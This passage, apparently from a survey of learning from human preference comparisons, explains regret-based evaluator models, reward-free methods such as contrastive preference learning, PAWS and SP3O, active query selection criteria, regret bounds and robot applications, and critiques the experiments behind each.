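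Regret assigns blame to each step separately. It also makes segments with different starting states easier to compare, because a robot that starts beside the exit gets no credit for its position. Regret and summed rewards predict the same answers when two complete attempts start from the same state and chance plays no part, so the choice between them matters mainly for segments.

### What the answers would reveal

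Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine which policies are optimal, whether or not the evaluator makes mistakes. The segments with zero regret rank highest and contain only optimal actions, so they show what to do in each state.

Comparisons based on sums carry no such guarantee. Suppose the robot can leave the maze in one step with a penalty of 10 or in two steps with a penalty of 4 each. An error-free evaluator who compares single steps prefers the step with the penalty of 4. The evaluator would give the same answer if the two steps had penalties of 6 each, even though the one-step route would then have the lower total penalty.

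Comparisons based on regret can also determine the constant added to every step's reward, which cancels out when equal-length segments are compared by total reward. If each step earned 1 point instead of losing 1, the regret model would favour the robot that drives away from the exit, so the evaluator's answers can rule this reward out.

In another of their examples, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9. In both cases, an evaluator who compares outcomes ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last. An evaluator who judges by regret prefers the risky action when the prize is 11, even in a segment where it loses, and the safe action when it is 9.

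Unlike a ranking of outcomes, comparisons based on regret can reveal which risks are worth taking. But they can do this only because the evaluator has already worked out whether each risk is worthwhile, which requires more than a short clip.

### The delivery study

Knox and colleagues used a simple driving game to test the two models on people. In the game, a delivery van moves around a 10 × 10 grid. Each step costs $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with a dollar more for a roadblock and a dollar less for a coin. Reaching the destination pays $50, and hitting a sheep costs $50. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, learned these amounts and drove the van, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

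Using the true rewards, the regret model predicted these answers with a cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for predicting 50% every time. Both models' losses are high partly because participants could answer "same", and any model's loss on that answer is at least 0.69. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to favour the segment that left the van in a better position relative to where it had started, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

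The researchers then used each model to learn a reward from the answers and computed the best policy for that reward. With batches of roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 answers or more, both models always did, although the regret model usually did slightly better. The researchers had collected a second round of answers solely to help the sum model. Without those answers, its policy did worse than driving at random.

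This is good evidence that people consider where a segment leads. It is weaker evidence for regret, because other models that include the final state's value might also have predicted preferences better than summed reward. The van's moves also had no random outcomes, so the study doesn't show whether people forgive bad luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training and interface design can influence which they judge.

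Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that the evaluator may not know the optimal policy and so cannot estimate how far a segment falls short of it. Knox and colleagues had anticipated this problem and designed their grid so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best ones were often hard to find. Regret still predicted the answers better. This is a reasonable reply for a small grid that participants had practised on, but much less convincing for a robot arm with seven joints.

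Assmus and colleagues assume instead that evaluators extrapolate the behaviour they are watching. In their model, a segment's score is the sum of its rewards plus an estimate of what the same policy would earn afterwards. This also favours the robot that drives towards the exit and is less demanding for the evaluator. But it doesn't subtract the value of the starting state, so a robot that dawdles beside the exit can outscore one that drives perfectly from the far corner. Assmus and colleagues did not test the model on people.

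### From regret straight to a policy

Fitting a reward to regrets takes a lot of computation, because every change to the reward can change the optimal policy and therefore all the regrets. To reduce this work, Knox and colleagues prepare a set of policies and calculate how much of each reward feature every policy collects. For any new reward weights, they can then quickly find the best of these policies and use its values in place of the optimal ones. Their algorithm requires a reward that is linear in the features.

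In 2023, Joey Hejna and colleagues proposed *contrastive preference learning*, which removes the reward from the calculation altogether. The derivation has four steps:

1. Assume that the evaluator judges by regret. The probability of an answer then depends on the total advantage of each segment.
2. Give the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably, with a weight of α. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms do this to encourage exploration. If the values include this bonus, the optimal policy takes action a in state s with probability π*(a | s) = exp(A*(s, a)/α), where A* is the advantage.
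3. Take logarithms, which gives A*(s, a) = α · ln π*(a | s). An action's advantage is now a function of how often the optimal policy would choose it.
4. Substitute this into the preference formula, with Σ₁ and Σ₂ as sums over the steps of the two segments:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · [Σ₁ ln π(a | s) − Σ₂ ln π(a | s)])).

The formula contains no reward, so ordinary supervised learning can adjust the policy directly to make the evaluator's answers as probable as possible. Suppose α = 1 and each segment has two steps. If the policy gives each action in the first segment a probability of 0.5 and each action in the second a probability of 0.25, the products of these probabilities are 0.25 for the first segment and 0.0625 for the second. The predicted probability that the evaluator prefers the first segment is then 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8.

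The credit-assignment problem remains, however. Probabilities of 0.9 and about 0.28 for the first segment's actions also multiply to 0.25, so the predicted answer is the same. Another problem is that the loss depends only on the difference between the two segments, so training can reduce it by making the actions in both less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected actions falls faster. The lost probability then goes to actions that nobody has judged.

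The learned policy is also tied to its environment. If someone moves the exit of a maze, a reward for single steps can still apply, but the advantages in this method measure each action against the best policy for the old maze.

### Segments in training, single steps in use

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, attribute much of the difficulty to a mismatch between training and use. Training checks a reward or advantage model only on its totals over segments. The agent then uses the model's values for single steps, which can be badly wrong even if all the totals are right.

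Their method, preference learning with advantage-weighted segments (PAWS), uses segment totals throughout. It starts from a fixed collection of segments and fits an advantage function A to the evaluator's comparisons. Each segment τ then receives the weight

w(τ) = exp(A(τ)/λ),

where A(τ) is the total advantage of its steps. Finally, the policy learns to imitate the actions in the segments, with more influence from those that have higher weights.

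The number λ controls how selective the imitation is. With λ = 1, three segments with totals of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 7.4, 2.7 and 1. A standard formula for the effective number of samples, (Σw)² / Σw², gives 2.0, so the policy learns about as much as it would from two equally weighted segments. A smaller λ puts more of the weight on the best segment. PAWS sets λ so that the effective number is a chosen share of the data.

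PAWS gives every action in a segment the same weight, so it doesn't identify which step earned the preference. If a robot scrapes a wall on its way to the exit, the policy imitates the scrape along with the rest of the segment. The method relies on better segments generally containing better actions.

Taranovic and colleagues tested PAWS on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or inserting a peg, with 50 or 500 preferences per task. The table gives the average success rates. Behaviour cloning imitates the data without using preferences. P-IQL and Preference Transformer learn a utility and then use it to optimise the policy. Inverse preference learning, like contrastive preference learning, uses no separate reward model.

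| Method | 50 preferences | 500 preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| Contrastive preference learning | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| Inverse preference learning | 45.7% | 59.8% |
| P-IQL | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS, simple network | 50.8% | 78.3% |
| PAWS, transformer | 51.6% | 78.2% |

With 50 preferences, contrastive preference learning did worse than ignoring the preferences. A wrong model of the evaluator is unlikely to explain this, because the preferences came from a program that compared how likely an expert policy was to choose the actions in each segment. That is very close to what the method assumes about the evaluator.

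To test their explanation, Taranovic and colleagues kept the learned advantage function but weighted each action by its own score. With 500 preferences, the success rate fell from 78% to 67% for the simple network and to 63% for the transformer. Shortening the segments from 64 steps to 8, but only when updating the policy, lowered the transformer's success rate from 78.2% to 64.3%.

These results support the diagnosis, but they probably overstate the harm done by single-step scores. Preference Transformer also applies its model to single steps, according to Taranovic and colleagues, and still reached 73.5%. The data also suited PAWS, because the segments came from four versions of an agent saved at different stages of training, so each was likely to be good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to do better if segments mix good and bad actions. Even with whole-segment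 weights, the learned policies' action probabilities had an average rank correlation of only 0.22 with the expert's, compared with 0.05 for single-step weights.

On four simulated walking and running tasks, one version of PAWS or the other always had the highest average return, but the simple network was less reliable. With 50 preferences on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, it scored 810, while behaviour cloning scored 1,019.

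People supplied the preferences in only one small experiment. Ten volunteers each compared 50 pairs of videos for two of the arm tasks, and the researchers trained a separate policy on each person's answers. On door opening, PAWS succeeded 86% of the time with the simple network and 82% with the transformer. Preference Transformer reached 77%, behaviour cloning 74% and contrastive preference learning 56%. On button pressing, PAWS scored 56% and 57% and Preference Transformer scored 55%, a difference well within the margin of error.

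### Fresh comparisons at every update

PAWS learns from a fixed collection of segments, whereas SP3O, the method of Assmus and colleagues, collects new comparisons as the policy changes. SP3O cuts several of the agent's attempts into segments, which may start from different states. Several evaluators compare each pair, and the algorithm converts the share of votes into a score difference. If 36 out of 50 evaluators prefer the first segment, the difference is ln(0.72/0.28) = 0.94. With one vote per pair, this formula would give an infinite difference.

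The algorithm then makes the actions in the preferred segment more likely and those in the other less likely, in proportion to the difference. A limit on how far the probabilities can move in one update keeps training stable. All the actions in a segment again get the same credit, but a useless action should appear about as often in rejected segments as in preferred ones, so its effects tend to cancel, though this takes many comparisons.

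Assmus and colleagues prove that, on average, segments of length L push the policy in the same direction as full attempts would. The result requires evaluators to take into account what the policy will earn after the segment ends. If they misjudge this by up to ν, the error in estimating the policy's value from N steps of video is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

(1/(1 − γ)) · √(L · ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) · ν.

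Longer segments increase the first term because the same amount of video contains fewer of them. They reduce the second term because the evaluator has less of the future to guess. With γ = 0.99, going from 5 steps to 50 reduces the weight on the evaluator's misjudgement from 96% to 61% but makes the first term about three times as large. In a simulated running task, the best length increased with the amount of video the evaluator could watch, which is consistent with the formula.

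The researchers compared SP3O with three methods that also skip the reward model but compare whole attempts: Online DPO, P3O and ZPG. In three simulated robot tasks, with 100 runs per setting, SP3O performed as well or better as attempts became longer, while most of the others got worse. With the longest attempts, SP3O outperformed all three methods in each task using at least one of its three segment lengths.

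Another test used the algorithms to train GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, to write less toxic text. SP3O compared single sentences instead of whole passages. It did better than Online DPO and about as well as P3O on passages of up to 64 tokens (words or parts of words). With longer passages, SP3O reduced toxicity faster, while the other two slowed down.

Programs made all the comparisons. In the robot tasks, the program calculated the reward the agent went on to receive after each segment, which a person would have had to guess. None of the competing methods used a reward model either, so the experiments don't show whether leaving it out is an advantage.

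In the tests, all the methods that compare two attempts by the same policy received the same amount of video, but not the same number of answers. With attempts of 1,000 steps and segments of 20, SP3O gets 50 times as many pairs from the same video. It uses 2,250 pairs per update, each with 50 votes, or more than 11 million answers over the 100 updates. Assmus and colleagues accept that the method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggest using AI evaluators or choosing the queries more selectively.

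## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

At four seconds per answer, one person would need about 17 months without a break to give the 11 million answers that SP3O uses in its robot tasks. Many of these answers would teach the agent very little, because it could have predicted them or because the query concerns behaviour it will never use. Active learning is meant to avoid such queries. Selecting queries this way takes extra computation, so it is only worth doing if it requires many fewer answers than picking pairs at random.

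### How much one answer can tell

Each answer to a comparison carries at most one bit of information, so n answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities. Ten trajectories can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, which is between 2²¹ and 2²², so sorting them takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case. Ten trajectories form 45 pairs, so an agent that skips pairs whose order follows from earlier answers can avoid up to about half the queries. Finding only the best trajectory takes nine comparisons, since each of the others has to lose once.

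A utility function can save more, because one answer then bears on many trajectories. Suppose eight utility functions are equally likely and the evaluator never errs. If four of them predict one answer to a query and four predict the other, the answer rules out half the list, and three such queries identify the right function. If the functions split 7 to 1, the answer will most likely rule out only one. The expected information is the *entropy* of the answer,

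H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p),

where p is the probability of one of the two answers. An even split (p = 1/2) yields 1 bit, and a 7-to-1 split (p = 7/8) yields 0.54 bits.

### Ignorance and ambiguity

Real evaluators make mistakes, so an answer can be unpredictable without being informative. It may be unpredictable because the agent is still uncertain about what the evaluator wants. But the agent may also have already learned that the two behaviours are about equally good, in which case the evaluator will more or less guess.

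An agent can separate ignorance from ambiguity if it keeps several models that fit the answers so far. Let pᵢ be the probability, according to model i, that the evaluator prefers the first option. If the models are equally likely, the expected information about which of them is right is

I = H(average of the pᵢ) − average of the H(pᵢ).

This is the *mutual information* between the answer and the model. The first term measures how uncertain the agent is about the answer, and the second measures how uncertain it would still be, on average, if it knew the right model. Suppose three models all predict 0.5. Both terms are 1 bit, so the query is expected to provide no information. If the models predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average prediction is still 0.5, but the second term falls to about 0.65 bits, so the query is expected to provide about 0.35 bits.

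In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues introduced a different criterion for teaching robots, *volume removal*. After an answer, the agent multiplies the weight of each utility function by the probability that function gave to the answer. If p̄ is the average prediction, the total weight shrinks from 1 to either p̄ or 1 − p̄, depending on the answer. Volume removal chooses the query with the largest guaranteed reduction, min(p̄, 1 − p̄). Both queries in the example have p̄ = 0.5, so they get the highest possible score. With Bradley–Terry probabilities, a query that compares a trajectory with itself also gets this score. Erdem Bıyık and colleagues later used mutual information, which they usually called *information gain* and which gives that query a score of zero. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021) presents a software library that lets researchers try different query-selection techniques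 on the same problem.

*Disagreement*, the variance of the models' predictions, is a criterion that takes less computation. It is also zero for the query on which all three models predict 0.5, but it only roughly measures information. Predictions of 0.6 and 0.4 have the same variance as predictions of 0.99 and 0.79, but the expected information is 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.09 bits for the second.

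A weakness of these criteria is that they ignore how the agent will use the information. The maze robot might use a query to learn exactly how much worse falling down the stairs is than driving into a wall, even though a good policy would avoid both.

### Beliefs about the policy

Asking about the policy itself is one way to keep queries relevant. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli do this by keeping a probability distribution over policies θ. Their agent can choose a query in two ways.

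In *query by disagreement*, the agent asks for a comparison only if two policies drawn from this distribution produce trajectories that differ by more than a threshold. Otherwise, it draws two new policies. The trajectories it shows therefore tend to be easy for a person to tell apart.

*Expected belief change* is more selective. The agent generates many candidate queries in this way and picks the one with the highest value of

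Σ P(y | D) · ∫ |P(θ | D) − P(θ | D, y)| dθ,

where D stands for the answers so far and the sum runs over the two possible answers y. The integral measures how far an answer would shift the agent's beliefs. For eight equally likely policies and an evaluator who never errs, an even split scores 1 and a 7-to-1 split scores 0.44.

Wilson and colleagues tested both methods on four simulated control problems, with a program as the evaluator. In mountain car, the agent needed more than 500 random queries to match 50 chosen by expected belief change. The gain was also large for balancing a pole on a cart. For swinging up a two-link robot called Acrobot, 25 random queries were enough, so active choice could save few queries. It barely helped with balancing a bicycle either, perhaps because the agent only asked about bicycles that started almost upright, where bad riding is easy to spot. Expected belief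 change did slightly better than query by disagreement on every problem except the bicycle, but took about ten times as long to compute.

The tenfold saving in mountain car was measured against a weak random baseline. That baseline drew its policies from the agent's initial distribution, ignoring every answer received since. Many of these policies behaved almost identically, and later queries resembled earlier ones. A fairer baseline would draw two policies from the *updated* distribution and show them without further selection. Because the experiment lacks this baseline, we can't tell how much of the saving came from choosing informative queries and how much from no longer showing policies that the answers had made unlikely.

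### Asking only what the next choice needs

APRIL, the 2012 method of Akrour and colleagues, compares each new attempt with the best one so far. An informative attempt is useful to it only if it might lead to better behaviour. The agent therefore chooses the attempt τ with the highest *expected utility of selection*,

EUS(τ) = average over U of max(U(τ), U(τ_best)),

where U ranges over the utility functions that fit the evaluator's answers. This is how good the agent expects the winner of the comparison to be.

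Suppose the best attempt so far has a utility of 5 under all eight functions. Attempt A would score 6 under four of them and 4 under the others. Attempt B would score 15 under one function and 0 under the other seven. Comparing A with the current best yields 1 bit of information, but the winner's expected utility is only 5.5. Comparing B with the current best yields 0.54 bits, and the winner's expected utility is (15 + 7 × 5)/8 = 6.25. APRIL would demonstrate B, because if B is worse, the agent still has its previous best attempt and has used only one query.

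Averaging over every possible utility function is too slow, so APRIL fits two, one assuming that the new attempt wins and one assuming that it loses. It gives more weight to whichever fits the earlier answers more easily. Akrour and colleagues tested this shortcut on an artificial problem in which the agent had to find the best of 1,000 points in 10, 20, 50 or 100 dimensions. The shortcut closely matched a more exact calculation, but random selection caught up as the number of dimensions grew. This suggests that actively choosing comparisons may help less in complicated tasks.

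On the mountain car and cancer treatment tasks, APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning after 15 demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning had received an expert demonstration at the start and needed about seven rounds on mountain car and two on the cancer task. APRIL also did much better than a general-purpose search algorithm. However, Akrour and colleagues didn't test random queries on these two tasks, so APRIL's choice of queries may have little to do with how few answers it needed.

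### An evaluator whose mistakes depend on the queries

APRIL assumes that the evaluator's rankings are consistent. *Programming by Feedback* (2014), by Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, allows for mistakes. In its model, the evaluator is always right when two attempts differ in utility by more than δ. Below that, the probability of a correct answer falls steadily, from 100% at a difference of δ to 50% at zero. Because δ is unknown, the agent treats every value between 0 and some maximum M as equally likely. With a larger M, the agent gives less weight to the evaluator's answers.

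They tested what happens when the agent misjudges the evaluator, using a grid of 25 squares and, as the evaluator, a program that made mistakes at a known rate. When the agent trusted the evaluator too little, the evaluator made more mistakes, even though its δ came from the same range as before. The agent learned more slowly and so kept demonstrating poor attempts, which were close in utility and hard to rank. The extra mistakes then slowed its learning further.

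Mistakes therefore depend partly on which comparisons evaluators are asked to make. Akrour and colleagues describe the beginning of training as the critical stage, when every attempt looks equally hopeless. The end is also difficult, because good attempts differ only slightly. A selection criterion that ignores this difficulty can try evaluators' patience with comparisons that are informative only in theory.

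The grid took about 30 answers, the bicycle about 15, and the pole on the cart two. Akrour and colleagues compare their results with those of Wilson and colleagues, who needed about 15 queries for the pole and 20 for the bicycle. Nao, a small humanoid robot, needed 10 answers to reach a target pose in a version of the task with 13 states, and 24 answers in a version with 20 states.

The comparison favors the newer method, at least on the pole task. Its evaluator ranked attempts of up to 3,000 steps, while Wilson and colleagues showed clips of 10 or 20 steps. Its utility function also had only nine features, one of which measured how much time the pole spent near its balance point. An agent that only had to learn that this feature was good should need few answers. Again, the experiments didn't include random queries.

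### Choosing among stored attempts

Neural reward models need far more answers. In the talk *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour (2024) put the requirement at 500 or more, orders of magnitude more than earlier methods with active queries needed. This is partly because the models are larger and partly because the queries have changed. APRIL searches for a new policy whose attempt would be worth showing. With deep networks, such a search can require a full run of reinforcement learning between queries, so most deep methods choose from attempts the agent has already made during training.

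Christiano and colleagues train three reward models and ask for comparisons of the pairs of segments on which the models' predictions vary most. This method can miss an error that all three models share, because their predictions agree. In some of the researchers' tests, choosing pairs this way led to worse results than choosing them at random.

Akrour argues that choosing queries by disagreement between reward models explores too much, because the agent doesn't need a reward model that is equally accurate everywhere. He cites a 2024 method by Hu and colleagues that picks its queries at random, but only from the agent's most recent attempts. The method has a single reward model, so it can't measure disagreement, yet it improved on the methods it was compared with. Recent attempts show what the current policy does, so the answers bear on decisions the agent is facing. Akrour worries that attempts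 by the same policy may look so alike that a person can't rank them.

The term "random queries" therefore covers very different baselines. Random queries from untrained policies did badly in mountain car, but random queries from recent attempts can beat queries chosen by a measure of uncertainty. A reported advantage over random queries is hard to interpret unless the reader knows where the random pairs came from.

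### Exploring the environment and the evaluator

The evaluator can judge only what the agent has done, so no selection rule can make up for a poor collection of attempts. The agent has to discover both what the environment allows and what the evaluator wants, and progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the other. For example, an agent can find out whether a door opens by pushing it, but it needs the evaluator's answers to learn whether scratching the door is acceptable.

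Some methods let the agent explore before asking for comparisons. Lee and colleagues (2021), according to Akrour, first rewarded the agent for visiting unfamiliar states, which filled its memory with varied attempts. This reduced the number of answers needed on several simulated walking tasks. Other methods add a bonus to the learned reward wherever the reward models disagree. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, object that such a bonus doesn't guarantee that the agent will explore far enough in long tasks. Their method steers the agent towards trajectories that the evaluator liked, but it also uses a numerical reward from the environment, which many preference-based tasks don't have.

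Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, combine both kinds of exploration in one plan. The agent learns several models of the environment, several reward models and several estimates of long-term value. Before each action, it imagines many short sequences of actions and scores each one by

Σ γᵗ · (r + λ_r · σ_r + λ_d · σ_d) + γᴴ · (q + λ_q · σ_q),

where the sum runs over the H steps of the plan. The symbols r and q are the average predicted reward and final value, and each σ measures the disagreement among the models of the reward (r), the environment's dynamics (d) or the value (q). The weights λ adjust themselves during training. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. It is therefore drawn towards places where it expects to do well or has something to learn.

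Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm problems. A program answered between 500 and 10,000 queries per task. The table shows the success rate averaged over all of training, so methods that learn early score higher.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1% |
| Without the bonus for uncertain rewards | 75.5% |
| Without the bonus for uncertain values | 74.3% |
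| Without the bonus for uncertain dynamics | 69.8% |
| Without the method's choice of queries | 69.3% |
| Without any of the four | 62.6% |

Two competing methods that don't plan with a model of the environment averaged about 61%. Curiosity about the environment seems to have mattered more than curiosity about the reward, at least while the agent was acting. The choice of queries also mattered. But these averages come from few runs, and many individual tasks had standard errors above 10 percentage points, so the smaller differences may well be noise.

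UBP2's rule for choosing queries is odd because it can score an uninformative query as highly as an informative one. It scores each pair of segments by adding the average and standard deviation of the reward models' predicted probabilities that the first segment wins. If half the models give the first segment a probability of 1 and half give it 0, the answer would provide one bit of information, and the score is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If all the models give it a probability of 1, the answer would provide no information, but the score is still 1 + 0 = 1. Swapping the two segments in the second case would lower the score to 0.

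In Nabail and colleagues' comparison, the rule nevertheless beat both disagreement and entropy on the harder tasks. On door opening, choosing the pairs with the most uncertain answers gave an average success rate of 0.1%. Perhaps pairs with a clear predicted winner help because they usually contain at least one good segment. That would fit Akrour's complaint that measures of uncertainty make the agent search in the wrong places.

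When the agent had to work from camera images, a method without planning did better than UBP2 at making a simulated cheetah run. The answer budgets are also large for a method meant to reduce the number of answers needed. A person taking three to five seconds per answer would need 8 to 14 hours to give the 10,000 answers for the hammer task, on which UBP2's average success rate was 30%.

### What the regret bounds guarantee

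Theorists judge exploration by *regret*, which here means the total return an agent loses while learning. (Knox and colleagues use the same word for the shortcomings of a single segment.) If J(π) is the expected return of policy π, the regret after N attempts is

R(N) = Σ [J(π*) − J(πₙ)],

where π* is the best policy and πₙ is the one the agent used in attempt n. If R(N) grows more slowly than N, the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero. With regret proportional to √N, for example, the average loss after 10,000 attempts is a tenth of what it was after 100.

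Ellen Novoseller and colleagues proposed *dueling posterior sampling* in 2020, which is guaranteed to find the most preferred policy. As Akrour describes it, the agent draws two reward functions from its current beliefs, works out the best policy for each, and asks the evaluator to compare one trajectory from each policy. A policy therefore appears in queries roughly in proportion to the probability the agent assigns to its being the best. The agent never asks about behaviour that is bad under every plausible reward, even if it is uncertain how bad that behaviour is. It must solve two reinforcement-learning problems per query, but a later version by Wu and colleagues halves this work by reusing the previous policy for one side of the comparison.

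Later proofs cover more general tasks. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists results for environments with a linear structure and for families of functions with a finite *Eluder dimension*, which is roughly the length of the longest series of queries in which no answer follows from the earlier ones. For a utility that is linear in a known list of features, this dimension is about the number of features. These proofs typically assume that the true utility belongs to the family the agent considers and that a known formula links utilities to answers. Both assumptions soon fail if the evaluator tires or changes their mind.

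Nabail and colleagues also prove that UBP2's regret grows more slowly than N, the number of attempts in the environment (not the number of answers). This holds if the agent always finds the best plan, its errors in estimating long-term values shrink, and its reward and environment models give reliable estimates of how wrong they might be. They concede that the theory doesn't make the role of preference learning fully explicit. The theorem assumes a reliable reward model, so it doesn't show how many queries it takes to get one.

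Another problem is the size of the bound, which depends on how much N observations can reveal about the environment and the reward. For one standard family of smooth functions, this quantity grows like (ln N)^(d+1), where d is the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions and 1,000 attempts, that is about 1.7 billion. Unless the omitted constants are tiny, the bound far exceeds anything the agent could lose in 1,000 attempts. The proof establishes that the approach is sound in the long run, but experiments are needed to justify using it on a robot arm.

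### Ten answers and a large dataset

OPRIDE avoids exploring the environment altogether. It starts from a fixed collection of trajectories without rewards and asks for only ten comparisons per task. Yang and colleagues choose them for what they reveal about the best policy. After each answer, the agent refits several reward models and trains a value function V on each. It then looks for the pair of trajectories with the largest value of

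|(V₁(τ₁) − V₂(τ₁)) − (V₁(τ₂) − V₂(τ₂))|,

where V₁ and V₂ are two of the value functions. Suppose V₁ gives the trajectories values of 10 and 3, while V₂ gives them 4 and 8. The expression equals |6 − (−5)| = 11, and the evaluator's answer will count against one of the two functions. If V₁ were simply 5 points higher than V₂ for every trajectory, the expression would be zero, as it should be, since no comparison could tell them apart. Using values instead of rewards means that a disagreement counts only to the extent that it affects long-term results.

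After the queries, OPRIDE also makes the agent more cautious by lowering the discount factor where the value functions disagree most, so that doubtful rewards far in the future count for less. To measure the effect of the queries alone, Yang and colleagues kept the lower discount factor and changed only the queries. The table gives the scores for seven Meta-World tasks.

| Task | Random | Disagreement | OPRIDE |
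|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| Button press | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| Door closing | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
| Faucet closing | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
| Peg insertion | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| Reaching | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| Sweeping | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |
| *Average* | 58.1 | 56.8 | 83.5 |

This comparison is the cleanest evidence that the choice of queries can matter a great deal, because the random queries come from the same dataset as the others and everything else stays the same. Choosing queries by disagreement gains nothing on average over random choice, while OPRIDE gains 25 points. But about two thirds of that gain comes from two tasks, peg insertion and sweeping. For pressing a button, random queries do just as well.

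Ten answers can teach a robot arm a task, even though they carry at most ten bits, because most of the information comes from the dataset. Yang and colleagues prove an error bound, for an idealised version of the method, that separates the effects of the answers and the dataset. One part shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of answers, so halving it takes about four times as many answers. The other part depends on the size of the dataset and on how well it covers good behaviour, and more answers don't reduce it.

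An agent can sometimes do almost as well with the dataset alone. Yang and colleagues trained the same algorithm with a reward of zero for every step, so it learned nothing about the task from any evaluator. On a pushing task it scored 57.5, compared with 59.1 for OPRIDE. On sweeping it scored 29.0, almost exactly the same as the agent with ten random queries, which had apparently learned nothing useful from the answers. Ten queries chosen by OPRIDE raised the score to 78.5.

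## Robots taught by comparisons

The robot arm that OPRIDE taught with ten answers existed only in simulation. On a physical robot, every attempt takes time and adds wear, and a bad one can break something. Policy racing, for instance, might run ten candidate policies 100 times each in one batch. At 30 seconds per attempt, that batch would take a robot more than eight hours.

Most practical applications of preference-based learning are in robotics and board games, according to the 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues. A robot has to finish its task without straining its motors or hitting obstacles, often among people who know nothing about robotics. Many of the qualities these people want in its movements are easy to recognise but hard to express as a number. In *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016) note that people hand each other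 things many times a day almost without thinking, yet it is unclear which measurements would capture a fluid handover.

Even a designer who knows what to measure may need extra equipment to measure it, while a human evaluator can judge the robot by watching. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, mention accelerometers to detect whether a door has opened, thermal cameras to detect pouring, and motion capture to track objects.

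### Learning without a model of the robot

One way to save attempts is to keep learning from old ones. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, did this without a model of the environment, so their agent neither knew nor estimated how the robot's state would change after each action. The agent repeats four steps:

1. Fit a utility function to all the evaluator's answers so far.
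2. Use it to estimate the long-term value of each action, based on every step the agent has ever recorded.
3. Improve the policy, but keep it close to the previous one.
4. Make ten new attempts, and ask the evaluator to compare the most promising one with the best attempt so far.

The utility is linear in the features of each state and adds up, with discounting, over a trajectory. As before, d is the preferred trajectory's lead over the rejected one. The researchers tried two ways of choosing the weights. The simpler one maximises the sum of all the leads, counts negative leads double, and keeps every weight between −1 and 1. The other is Bayesian. With n answers, each answer multiplies the likelihood of a set of weights by

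((n − 1)/n) · [d > 0] + (1/n) · 1/(1 + exp(−m · d)),

where [d > 0] is 1 if the weights agree with the answer and 0 if they don't, and the last fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability with reliability m.

With ten answers, this factor is between 0.95 and 1 for an answer that the weights agree with, and at most 0.05 for one they contradict. Larger leads on the other nine answers can raise the likelihood by a factor of at most 1.6, while contradicting one answer lowers it by a factor of at least 19. Contradicting one answer to get larger leads on the others therefore always lowers the Bayesian likelihood. The simpler method accepts a contradiction of 1 point whenever it adds more than 2 points of lead on the other answers.

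The utility function changes after every answer, so the agent recalculates the utility of all its recorded steps before estimating values. For each step, it also draws a new action from its current policy for the state that followed. Steps recorded under an old policy can then help evaluate the current one.

The policy update maximises the estimated values under a limit on the KL between the new policy and the old, also known as *relative entropy*. Within a state, the solution is

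new probability of a ∝ old probability of a · exp(Q(s, a)/η),

where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, and η depends on the limit. Suppose two actions are equally likely and have values of 2 and 1. With η = 1, the better action's probability rises to 73%, and with η = 0.1 it rises to 99.995%. A strict limit leads to a large η, so the policy changes slowly and keeps producing varied attempts for the evaluator to compare.

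Wirth and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks: a grid of 25 squares, balancing a bicycle, swinging up a pendulum, and Acrobot, the two-link robot. The method used about 25 comparisons each on the grid and the bicycle, 40 on the pendulum and 16 on Acrobot. At ten attempts per round, it made between 150 and 400 attempts per task, which is plausible for a physical robot.

On the grid, the method outperformed Programming by Feedback, a 2014 method by Akrour and colleagues. On Acrobot, where the score is roughly minus the number of steps the robot needs, it reached a median of −211, compared with −385 for a 2013 method by Wirth and Fürnkranz. The bicycle results are not directly comparable with earlier ones. The simpler way of fitting the utility did well on every task and took less than a tenth of a second, while the Bayesian one took 80 to 150 seconds.

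In these experiments, a program made the comparisons without error, because it ranked trajectories by their true rewards or by the number of steps they took. The researchers also tuned several settings by hand on the tasks themselves. Someone with a new robot and no reward function would have no score to tune against. On Acrobot, random movements rarely reach the goal, so the researchers made sure every run produced a usable comparison within three rounds.

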